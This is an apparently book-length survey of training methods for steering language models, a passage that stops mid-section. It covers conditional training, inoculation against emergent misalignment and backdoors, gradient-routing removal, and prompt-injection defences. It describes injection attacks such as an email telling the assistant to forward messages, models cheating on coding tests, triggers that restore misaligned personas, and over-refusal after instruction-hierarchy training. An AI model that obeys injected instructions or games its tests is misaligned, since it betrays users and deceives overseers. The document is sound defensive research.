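In 2023 most developers trained a model to imitate web text and tried to correct its behaviour afterwards. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether it was better to include human preferences from the start. Their most successful method, conditional training, works as follows:

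1. A program scores each segment of a document, which is a sentence or a line of code.
2. It puts a good marker before segments that reach a threshold and a bad marker before the rest.
3. The model trains on everything with ordinary next-token prediction.
4. To generate text, the program starts with the good marker and sets the probability of the bad marker to zero.

A training text might read "(good) The film is long. (bad) Only an idiot would enjoy it." For segments x¹ to xⁿ with markers c¹ to cⁿ, training maximises

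log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

Korbak and colleagues used CTRL's method but marked segments of text instead of whole documents, which they found worked substantially better. They left 1% of sentences unmarked, which made the model slightly better at handling text without markers.

They compared conditional training with four other methods:

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop the document and repeat better ones instead |
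| Unlikelihood | Lower the probability of each token in the segment by maximising log(1 − p) |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiply the segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is its score |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, but with the score measured against the model's own estimate of it |

Filtering and conditional training change only the data, while the other three methods change the training objective, so the study is a rare matched comparison of the two approaches. All the models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide.

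Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of text generated without a prompt from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Korbak and colleagues also measured how much each model's predictions differed from those of the much larger GPT-3, as a rough test of general ability. Conditional training was the only method never beaten on both measures by another method in any of the three tasks. Filtering was also good at reducing unwanted text, but it caused the largest loss of general ability in two of the tasks.

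The two regression methods did little to reduce toxicity. A sentence's score R ranges from −1 (certainly toxic) to 0 (harmless). With β set to 1 for this task, reward-weighted regression still gives a certainly toxic sentence e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one. The model therefore still learns toxic text, with no marker to distinguish it from the rest.

Conditional training was less successful at preserving programming ability. On HumanEval, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

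Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts meant to provoke unwanted output, using its most successful earlier prompts as examples. Conditional training and filtering resisted these attacks best overall, although unlikelihood training was the most robust against toxicity and the least robust against leaks of personal information. The attacks were still becoming more effective against every model after ten rounds. As with CTRL's "Wikipedia" code, the rest of the prompt could outweigh the marker.

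Introducing feedback later in training worked less well. On personal information, the model with markers throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better). The best model that received feedback only in the second half of training scored 0.0018, and the best one that received it only in the last tenth scored 0.0023. Part of the difference may come from adding new markers to a trained model, which worsened performance for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shortest fine-tuning run.

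These models were tiny by current standards, but developers soon tried the idea on a larger scale. Korbak and colleagues mention Google's PaLM 2, whose developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Tagging harmful text and avoiding the tag

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a single tag to mark potentially unsafe text and making several other changes to the data. Classifiers rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and a program inserted the tag at random places in unsafe passages only. The number of tags was 5% of the passage's length, so a passage of 1,000 tokens gets about 50.

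Because the tags appear throughout a passage, the model learns to predict them from the text before them. After text it recognises as unsafe, the correct probability of a tag is roughly 5%, while after safe text it is close to zero. The tag's probability can therefore serve as a built-in harm detector.

Maini and colleagues used this detector in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate texts, extends each one by a token and retains the most probable results. The safe version first computes how probable the tag would be as the next token after each candidate, and discards the half with the highest values. Here is one step with invented numbers, where the program keeps two candidates:

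| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag next | Ordinary search | Safe search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.040 | Keep | Discard |
| B | 0.30 | 0.001 | Keep | Keep |
| C | 0.20 | 0.020 | Discard | Discard |
| D | 0.10 | 0.002 | Discard | Keep |

The rule is relative, so the program keeps half the candidates even if all of them are harmful and discards half even if all are harmless. It also needs a prediction for every candidate, including those it discards.

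The tests measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. After safety training, all versions had a rate near zero. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on GSM8K's mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. This undid much of the safety training in the ordinary model:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
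| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with texts explaining why content is harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, with the harmfulness tag | About 8% |

Removing all unsafe text from the training data made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without such text does not learn how to respond to it. This result supports Korbak and colleagues' decision to mark bad text instead of discarding it.

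When Maini and colleagues added the tag only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They concluded that the tag has to be present from the start. But the model with the 8% rate was also trained on the rewritten texts, refusals and explanations, and these had reduced the rate to 20% without any tag. If standard pretraining lacked these texts, as its name suggests, the timing of the tag explains only part of the gap between 30% and 8%.

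### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses a label to prevent unwanted behaviour, whereas the label in conditional training elicits wanted behaviour. Developers train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two teams published the method at the same time under the same name.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the examples instead began with an instruction to capitalise, it later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

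They attribute this to how surprising the training text is. Training raises the correct token's score before the softmax in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, adding the instruction reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.1. Training with the instruction therefore puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

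The same dependence was a defect in MeCo's experiments, where a model trained with source labels throughout did worse when the label was missing. Inoculation deliberately creates this kind of dependence for behaviour the developers don't want.

The meaning of the instruction matters, since a similar prompt that did not mention the unwanted trait had no effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a smaller model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob", and that sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

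The more practical tests examined emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Inoculation also weakened a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger sets off bad behaviour, even though the prompt described the trigger only as "an unusual token".

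*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can still learn a useful skill from flawed examples. It used four kinds of data: programs written only to pass a visible test, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern in the ratings, mathematics answers that always agreed with the user, and toxic but persuasive Reddit replies. Suitable prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases and largely preserved the skill. With two of the four prompts for the programming data, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, although every training example was a cheating solution.

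Prompts that brought out more of the trait before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But small changes in wording could greatly weaken the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against excessive agreement, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Early results also suggested that the effect weakens with longer training, and two of six models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

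### Triggers that remain

Inoculation teaches a model when to show a trait, and the model may learn a broader condition than its developers intended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that made it adopt Hitler's identity when a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, it gave Hitler as its name in 31% of answers. They also trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers, and one did not improve. With the training prompt restored, the rate in the other nine rose to nearly 100%.

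Prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many answers, though the rate varied widely between models. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close variants of it restored the persona. In a separate test with insecure code, even a request to be "maximally truth-seeking" made an inoculated model, but not the original GPT-4.1, give misaligned answers.

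Conditional behaviour learned from data can also survive later safety training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The model then passed the usual tests, but it still gave a few misaligned answers when a prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string.

The choice of training examples affects how often the inoculation prompt later triggers misalignment. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, the prompt triggered misalignment in 11.6% of responses, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the examples also lowered the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

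According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts and reasoning, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. Citing Anthropic's risk reports, Africa and Holmes (2026) write in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that the company used inoculation with Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, with Claude Mythos Preview.

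Several studies in 2026 tried to make the condition narrower or harder to trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait and uses neutral prompts for clean ones. On average across six tests, this reduced the unwanted trait and preserved more of the wanted one, though not in every test.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to bring out harmful traits in a safety-trained model, perhaps because it refuses, and that a prompt that doesn't bring out a trait is usually a poor inoculation against it. The paper proposes replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that produces the trait during training. In Africa and Holmes's tests, the adapter lowered the response to a typed trigger in two of three models but also erased the trait they wanted to keep.

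Even when a label is a special token rather than an English sentence, the model can connect it with ordinary words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a quarantine token introduced between pretraining and fine-tuning. Prompts that described the setting as a quarantine raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. Prompts that used synonyms, or even negated the original instruction, often had a similar effect.

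### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach is to control which part of the network learns from the unwanted text, then delete that part. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea in *Gradient Routing*. A gradient specifies how each parameter should change to reduce the loss, and gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the training example.

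For a unit with output a and a mask m of 0 or 1, the program uses

output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The prediction is the same for either value of m. With m = 0, however, the example can't change the parameters that produced a through this path.

Cloud and colleagues remove a topic by adding extra units to the network, directing updates to those units when the model trains on examples of that topic, and deleting the units after training. The method still needs labels, but they control the updates and never appear in the model's input. It changes the training procedure as well as the architecture.

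The labels can be incomplete, which is an important advantage. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues directed the learning for just one word, "California", to a single component of the model's internal vectors. That component also came to represent related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", an effect they call absorption. When only part of the unwanted data was labelled, their method removed the topic more effectively than discarding the labelled data did.

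Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and some units in the feed-forward layers for the knowledge to be removed. Training then depends on the label:

| Text | Network used for the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | All of it | Only the reserved ones |
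| Labelled as safe to keep | Reserved parameters set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | All of it | All |

Training with the reserved parameters switched off prepares the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model processed 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After removal, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of that number. This leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

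They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its biology knowledge. In each layer, they had reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for that knowledge. At the same level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. Reaching a given level of general ability took about 5% to 6% more computation than with ordinary training.

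To test whether the knowledge was really gone, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology until they matched an ordinary model:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a finished model's knowledge of a topic | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

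Removal was about as durable as never training on the articles. But 350 steps are only 92 million tokens of biology, so someone who has the model's weights and suitable text can restore the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured biology knowledge only by the loss, because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

### Hiding or deleting

Labelling differs from removal mainly in that it leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, where other inputs may still trigger it, while removal aims to take it out. Tan and colleagues make the same distinction between inoculation and unlearning. In Safety Pretraining, Maini and colleagues criticise safety training after pretraining for suppressing harmful abilities without removing them, but their own tag doesn't remove them either.

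Africa and Holmes tried to design a simple label that users cannot access. They add a new token to the vocabulary and train only its vectors, using pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt during fine-tuning. The developer deletes the token's vectors before release, so users cannot produce the token by typing any text.

On a dataset of reckless sports advice, a conventionally inoculated Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when the English inoculation prompt was typed in. The rate was 0.1% for the model inoculated with the deleted token, and none of 21 kinds of typed prompt restored much of the trait. The behaviour was still in the models, however, because an attacker with access to the weights could search for strings of text that restored it almost fully in Google's Gemma model and about halfway in OLMo, an open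 model.

They also compared their token with GRAFT, a form of gradient routing for fine-tuning that sends updates from flagged examples into new parameters and then deletes them. One test used programming examples that cheat by writing the expected answer into the code. Without protection, OLMo cheated on 87.1% of new problems and Gemma on 98.5%. With protection, the results were:

| Model and measure | English prompt | Deleted token | Deleted parameters |
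|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: cheats when asked to | 80.9% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| OLMo: cheats when not asked to | 5.7% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| OLMo: correct programs | 60.3% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma: cheats when asked to | 80.1% | 73.7% | 2.4% |
| Gemma: cheats when not asked to | 5.3% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma: correct programs | 67.0% | 62.8% | 32.3% |

Deleting parameters suppressed cheating most thoroughly but also removed more of the useful skill, especially in Gemma. Gemma had cheated on request 96.9% of the time before fine-tuning, so a rate of 2.4% after GRAFT means that GRAFT removed more than the new training had added. The drop in correct programs suggests that some of this was general damage. In a few other tests, GRAFT's training failed or produced incoherent text. The deleted token also failed against excessive agreement and harassment. In the harassment test, typing the English request brought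 back more of the behaviour than it did after conventional inoculation.

Supporters of labels can reply that unwanted text often contains useful information. Labels let a model learn from it, and developers can use them without access to the network's internals. Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service, which would not have allowed them to mask gradients. Inoculation may also be good enough when the trait is mild and the developer controls the prompt.

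The other side replies that nobody can list every input that might act as a trigger, and that a developer who releases a model's weights loses control of the prompt. Even after removal, though, Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still put the missing information into the prompt, as with a model trained on filtered data.

Developers can still use the knowledge they remove. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run produces two models, a complete one for trusted users such as medical researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. This also makes behaviour conditional, but on which parameters the developer supplies rather than on what the user types.

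## Telling instructions from data: role markers and changed embeddings

Many applications use a language model to process text that the user did not write. An email assistant, for example, receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the inbox as one sequence of tokens. If an email contains an instruction to forward all other messages, the model may carry it out, although it was only supposed to read the email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. To resist it, the model must respond to a passage according to where the passage came from, even when someone has written the passage to prevent that.

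*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem of telling instructions from data to a flaw in early payphones. The phones used a 2,600-hertz tone to signal that a caller had hung up, and sent it on the same line as the caller's voice, so anyone who could produce the tone could make free calls. Telephone companies fixed this by separating control signals from speech. An ordinary language model has only one channel, its tokens. Developers can mark roles within that channel or change the network so that it receives the roles separately.

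### Role tokens and the instruction hierarchy

The usual way to mark roles is a chat template, a fixed layout of special tokens around each message. In Llama 3's template, reproduced in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one token opens a header, a word such as "system", "user" or "assistant" names the role, a second token closes the header, and a third ends the message. These role tokens work like CTRL's codes, except that a new one can appear with every message.

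The tokens don't determine what the model should do when messages conflict, so it has to learn this from examples. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranked the developer's system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output and the output of tools such as web search. They created two kinds of training data for this ranking:

- For compatible instructions, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into its parts and placed these at different levels. The model learned to give the same response as to the complete request.
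- For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent, or to refuse if it could not proceed. All instructions on web pages counted as conflicting.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version fine-tuned without them. Robustness improved by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, while general ability stayed about the same. Describing the hierarchy in the system message was much less effective than training on it. However, the trained model was more likely to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

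StruQ distinguishes only a trusted prompt and untrusted data. Chen and colleagues separated them with reserved tokens and used a filter to delete those tokens from the data. They then planted instructions in the data part of their training examples. For a prompt p, data d and correct response r, the change is

(p, d, r) → (p, d + p′ + d′, r)

where p′ and d′ are the prompt and data of another example. The correct response is still r, so training rewards the model for ignoring p′. Half of the examples stayed unchanged, a quarter received a planted instruction in this way, and in the last quarter the planted text also imitated the layout of a real prompt. Examples without a data part stayed as they were.

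Fine-tuning was too short to learn embeddings for the format's new tokens from scratch, so each new token's embedding started as a copy of the embedding of the ordinary word or symbol that token replaced.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against models with 7 billion parameters. AlpacaEval measures usefulness as the share of a model's answers that GPT-4 rates above an older model's.

| Test | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
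|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Attacks written by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Attacks optimised with the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |
| Usefulness (AlpacaEval) | 67.2% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

The data route stopped almost all the hand-written attacks with little loss of performance, but it was much weaker against attacks optimised for each task. Chen and colleagues attribute this weakness to their training examples, in which the planted instructions were unrelated to the task.

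Later methods give the model more informative feedback. SecAlign trains it on pairs of responses, making the one that follows the user more likely relative to the one that follows the planted instruction. In *SecOPD* (2026), the model answers an input that contains an attack, while a frozen copy scores each token of the answer as if the attack were absent. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to five levels of authority, compared with at most four in earlier published recipes.

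### Why a role token can fail

A role token marks only the boundary of a message, so for a word in the middle of a long document, the network has to infer from the context which boundary came last. Wu and colleagues expected this signal to weaken as documents get longer. Filtering keeps genuine role tokens out of a document, but it can't remove everything that resembles a user's request.

The network may also learn to infer the role from other clues. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models often relied on the type of task or on how close a passage was to the start of the text. More varied training data partly corrected this, but tended to fix one shortcut at a time. Changing the position numbers helped the models distinguish roles more reliably.

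In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role a model internally assigns to a passage. They put the same web texts inside different role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal vectors. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. On average, the probes gave the reasoning text an 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was still 83% without any tags, and labelling the whole conversation as user text did not lower it.

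The writing style was therefore a stronger signal than the tag. In a separate test of agents, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% of the time when they measured the most. CTRL's rating codes had a similar weakness, because the model had learned them together with the style of product reviews.

### Putting the role into every embedding

The program that assembles a prompt knows the source of each token, so it can pass this information to the network directly. In Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), each token x has a role number h: 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's output. The network adds a learned vector for the role to the token's usual embedding:

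e = E_token[x] + E_role[h]

BERT distinguished its two input sentences the same way. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, four roles add only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 parameters.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, used a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. Instructions keep their normal embeddings, while the network takes the numbers in each data token's embedding in pairs and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

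(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it, since 3 · (−1) + 1 · 3 = 0. The rotation adds no parameters, and it preserves the distances and angles among data tokens and therefore the relations between word meanings. Of eight angles tested on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

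In either design, the word "forward" has one embedding in a user's request and another in an email. An ordinary model starts with the same embedding for both, which *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) treats as central to the problem. The program assigns the marks by source, so an attacker can't remove them through the text of the email.

However, the model still has to learn to use the information a mark supplies. Zverev and colleagues trained probes to distinguish instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With either ISE or ASIDE, the probes were perfectly accurate at the start of the network. In later layers, accuracy with ISE fell to about that of a model without changed embeddings, while accuracy with ASIDE remained the highest. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*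 (2025) proposes another remedy, adding a trainable role vector in every layer.

### Comparisons with the same model and data

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning Llama 2 13B: with plain text markers, with reserved tokens and with ISE. They kept the training examples, number of passes and learning rate the same across the three. They made the comparison twice, once with ordinary examples and once with examples that contained planted instructions, as in StruQ. The table gives the share of attacks the models resisted. The familiar attacks resembled the planted instructions, and the altered attacks were new variants.

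| Training examples | Marking | Familiar attacks | Altered attacks | Usefulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Text markers | 50.8% | 47.1% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary | Reserved tokens | 50.6% | 50.7% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary | ISE | 66.4% | 61.1% | 72.1% |
| Planted instructions | Text markers | 92.3% | 80.5% | 73.4% |
| Planted instructions | Reserved tokens | 99.2% | 82.9% | 72.3% |
| Planted instructions | ISE | 99.8% | 90.3% | 73.8% |

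Changing the examples helped more than changing the embeddings. With reserved tokens, training on examples with planted instructions raised resistance to altered attacks by 32 points, whereas ISE with ordinary examples raised it by 10. ISE added a further 7 points when the model was also trained on planted instructions.

Zverev and colleagues compared reserved tokens, ISE and ASIDE on six base models. They trained every version on the same instruction data, which contained no planted instructions, and chose each version's training settings from the same range. The ordinary version had role tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data. ASIDE kept the same layout, so the experiment measures what the rotation adds to the markers.

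The main measure, SEP, puts an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores highly if it follows the instruction in the first position but not in the second. SEP utility measures how often the model carries out instructions in this test at all. Results for four of the models were:

| Base model | Separation: role tokens | ISE | ASIDE | Utility: role tokens | ISE | ASIDE |
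|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 57.3% | 66.3% |

ASIDE improved separation on all six models, but SEP utility fell on the two models not in the table, from 70.3% to 63.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% on Mistral 7B. Zverev and colleagues suspect that the Mistral drop reflects a fragile measure, because that model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

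Averaged over the models, ASIDE reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in text documents from 14.7% to 4.9%, and of attacks hidden in code from 15.3% to 8.8%. To check that the rotation caused the improvement, Zverev and colleagues took a finished ASIDE model and gave the planted instructions normal, unrotated embeddings. The model then followed them almost twice as often.

Wu and colleagues found that ISE reduced the success rate of familiar attacks on Llama 2 13B from 49% to 34% after ordinary training. In Zverev and colleagues' version of the test, ISE made little difference, with a rate of 44% compared with 45% for role tokens. The studies used different versions of the same instruction dataset and different training settings, so ISE's benefit seems to depend on such details. The ASIDE comparison is good evidence that changing the network can provide a benefit beyond that of role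 tokens, but it doesn't show that ASIDE is better than training on planted instructions.

*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) compared the methods more directly by training them all on the same examples with planted instructions, using Qwen3.5-9B as the base model. For the data-formatting approach, Penman added a small set of trainable weights and either marked the data with special tokens, marked it with text, or left it unmarked. For the architectural approach, Penman froze the original weights and added small networks that changed the internal vectors of every data token in all layers but the first. A simpler version added the same vector to all data tokens in a layer.

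| Method | SEP separation | SEP utility | TensorTrust attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Changed weights, no marker | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Changed weights, text delimiters | 97.4% | 80.3% | 12.2% |
| Changed weights, special tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |
| Frozen weights, one vector per layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Frozen weights, small networks | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

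All five defences separated instructions from data almost perfectly, even the one without a marker. The models with changed weights had partly learned to ignore any second request, even when it came from the user, which explains their lower utility. Marking every data token avoided most of this loss.

The comparison used the same base model, training examples and testing software, but the methods differed in which parameters training could change. The frozen weights may therefore account for some of the preserved utility. The Transformer architecture was also unchanged, so the result supports adding a separate channel for roles more than it supports redesigning the network.

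Special tokens can also be trained with the rest of the model frozen. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), a developer puts about five learned vectors before the whole prompt when security matters, much like a control code. When Penman tested these vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, separation was 80.7% and utility 55.3%, compared with 99.3% and 89.3% for the small networks. However, the training data differed, and the learned vectors don't mark which part of the prompt is data.

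### Results under adaptive attack

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers can keep trying until something works. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, compared SecAlign with an architectural defence using attackers trained against each model. Their defence adds gates to the attention mechanism, which works through many separate units called heads. Each head in each layer has a learned number g for every pair of roles, and the attention score becomes

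qk / √d + log σ(g)

where the first term is the usual score and σ converts g into a number between 0 and 1. This multiplies the attention weight by σ(g) before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If a request and an email would each receive half of the attention, gates of 0.9 and 0.1 change the shares to 90% and 10%. The causal mask is the extreme case, a gate of exactly zero. Petrov and colleagues had shown that a prefix cannot change the relative attention two words receive within a layer, which is what these gates do.

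Shilov and colleagues trained both defences for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the same preference pairs with the same objective. SecAlign adjusted 38 million parameters, while the gates adjusted 18,432, and the two also differed in learning rate and number of training passes. For Llama 3.3 70B, they used Meta's published SecAlign model. The first four rows below show the share of attacks that succeeded. The last two show accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, with five worked examples in the prompt.

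| Model and test | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B: fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B: strongest trained attacker | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: fixed attacks | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: strongest trained attacker | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B: MMLU-Pro | 68.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

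Tested only against fixed attacks, GPT-OSS-20B would have seemed to need no further defence. Trained attackers beat the data route most of the time and the gates much less often. Attackers with full access to the weights could still beat the gates 50% of the time, but they needed about three times as much computation as for the other versions. An attack based on the model's gradients succeeded against Penman's defence on 72% of test items. Further training against such attacks reduced this to 14%.

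SecAlign's low accuracy on MMLU-Pro came from its training format. The preference data consisted of single exchanges, and the Llama version often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. When the examples appeared as separate turns of a conversation, its accuracy was 54.0%. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data might fix this. They argue that the gates didn't learn this shortcut from the same data because the gates can change so little in the model.

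At the setting used against the trained attackers, the gates reduced the share of tasks GPT-OSS-20B completed on AgentDyn, a test of AI agents, from 58.3% to 41.7%. On the same test, Llama's share fell from 33.7% to 18.3% with gates but rose to 41.7% with SecAlign. The rate at which GPT-OSS-20B warned the user about a planted instruction also fell, from 11.0% to 3.1%.

ASIDE did worse when Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B. They trained two versions on the same ordinary examples with the same kind of added weights, but only one used the rotation. The rotation reduced the share of planted instructions the model followed from 80.0% to 2.1%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the model completed on AgentDojo, another agent test, from 64.2% to 8.4%.

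Retraining all the weights with the rotation raised AgentDojo performance only to 9.5%. In 79 of 95 tasks, this version never obtained any tool output. Only external data was rotated, so the model usually failed before it had received any rotated text. The failures therefore probably came from how fine-tuning had changed the weights. Zverev and colleagues had tested only single exchanges, where this problem could not appear.

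### What deployed models use

Commercial developers appear to rely mainly on training data. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI deployed the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI also trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow one. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary training data reinforces the hierarchy, because models usually follow system messages in the conversations it contains.

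This makes models harder to attack but not secure. Shilov and colleagues' strongest attacker succeeded in 36% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Penman cites a 2026 evaluation in which leading models followed planted instructions in 31% to 92% of cases. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary.

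Even a perfectly reliable mark works only if software outside the model labels each source correctly. Some tasks also require the model to follow instructions in a document, such as a software installation guide. Shilov and colleagues therefore recommend strict separation only for text the model should treat purely as data.

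## Switching reasoning on and off

Since 2025, many language models have been able to write out their reasoning before they answer. This makes them much better at hard mathematics and programming, but the reasoning can take thousands of tokens, which is wasteful if the user only wants a sentence translated. Developers therefore let users choose whether the model reasons first, or how much it reasons. Where developers have documented the mechanism, the choice reaches the model as text in its prompt, so it works like a control code.

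The main difficulty in switching reasoning on and off is that one set of weights has to learn two opposite behaviours, whereas with role markers the main problem was attackers.

### How Qwen3 learned two modes

Alibaba's Qwen team described its switch in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Users can add "/think" or "/no_think" to a message. After pretraining, the largest models went through four stages:

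1. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions taught the model to reason.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers improved its reasoning.
3. Fine-tuning on examples with and without reasoning merged the two modes.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the flags, improved general behaviour.

For the third stage, the team had the model solve the first-stage problems again and kept only the answers that passed a check as thinking examples, so that the new fine-tuning would not damage what the model had learned. The non-thinking examples covered many tasks, such as coding, translation and role-play.

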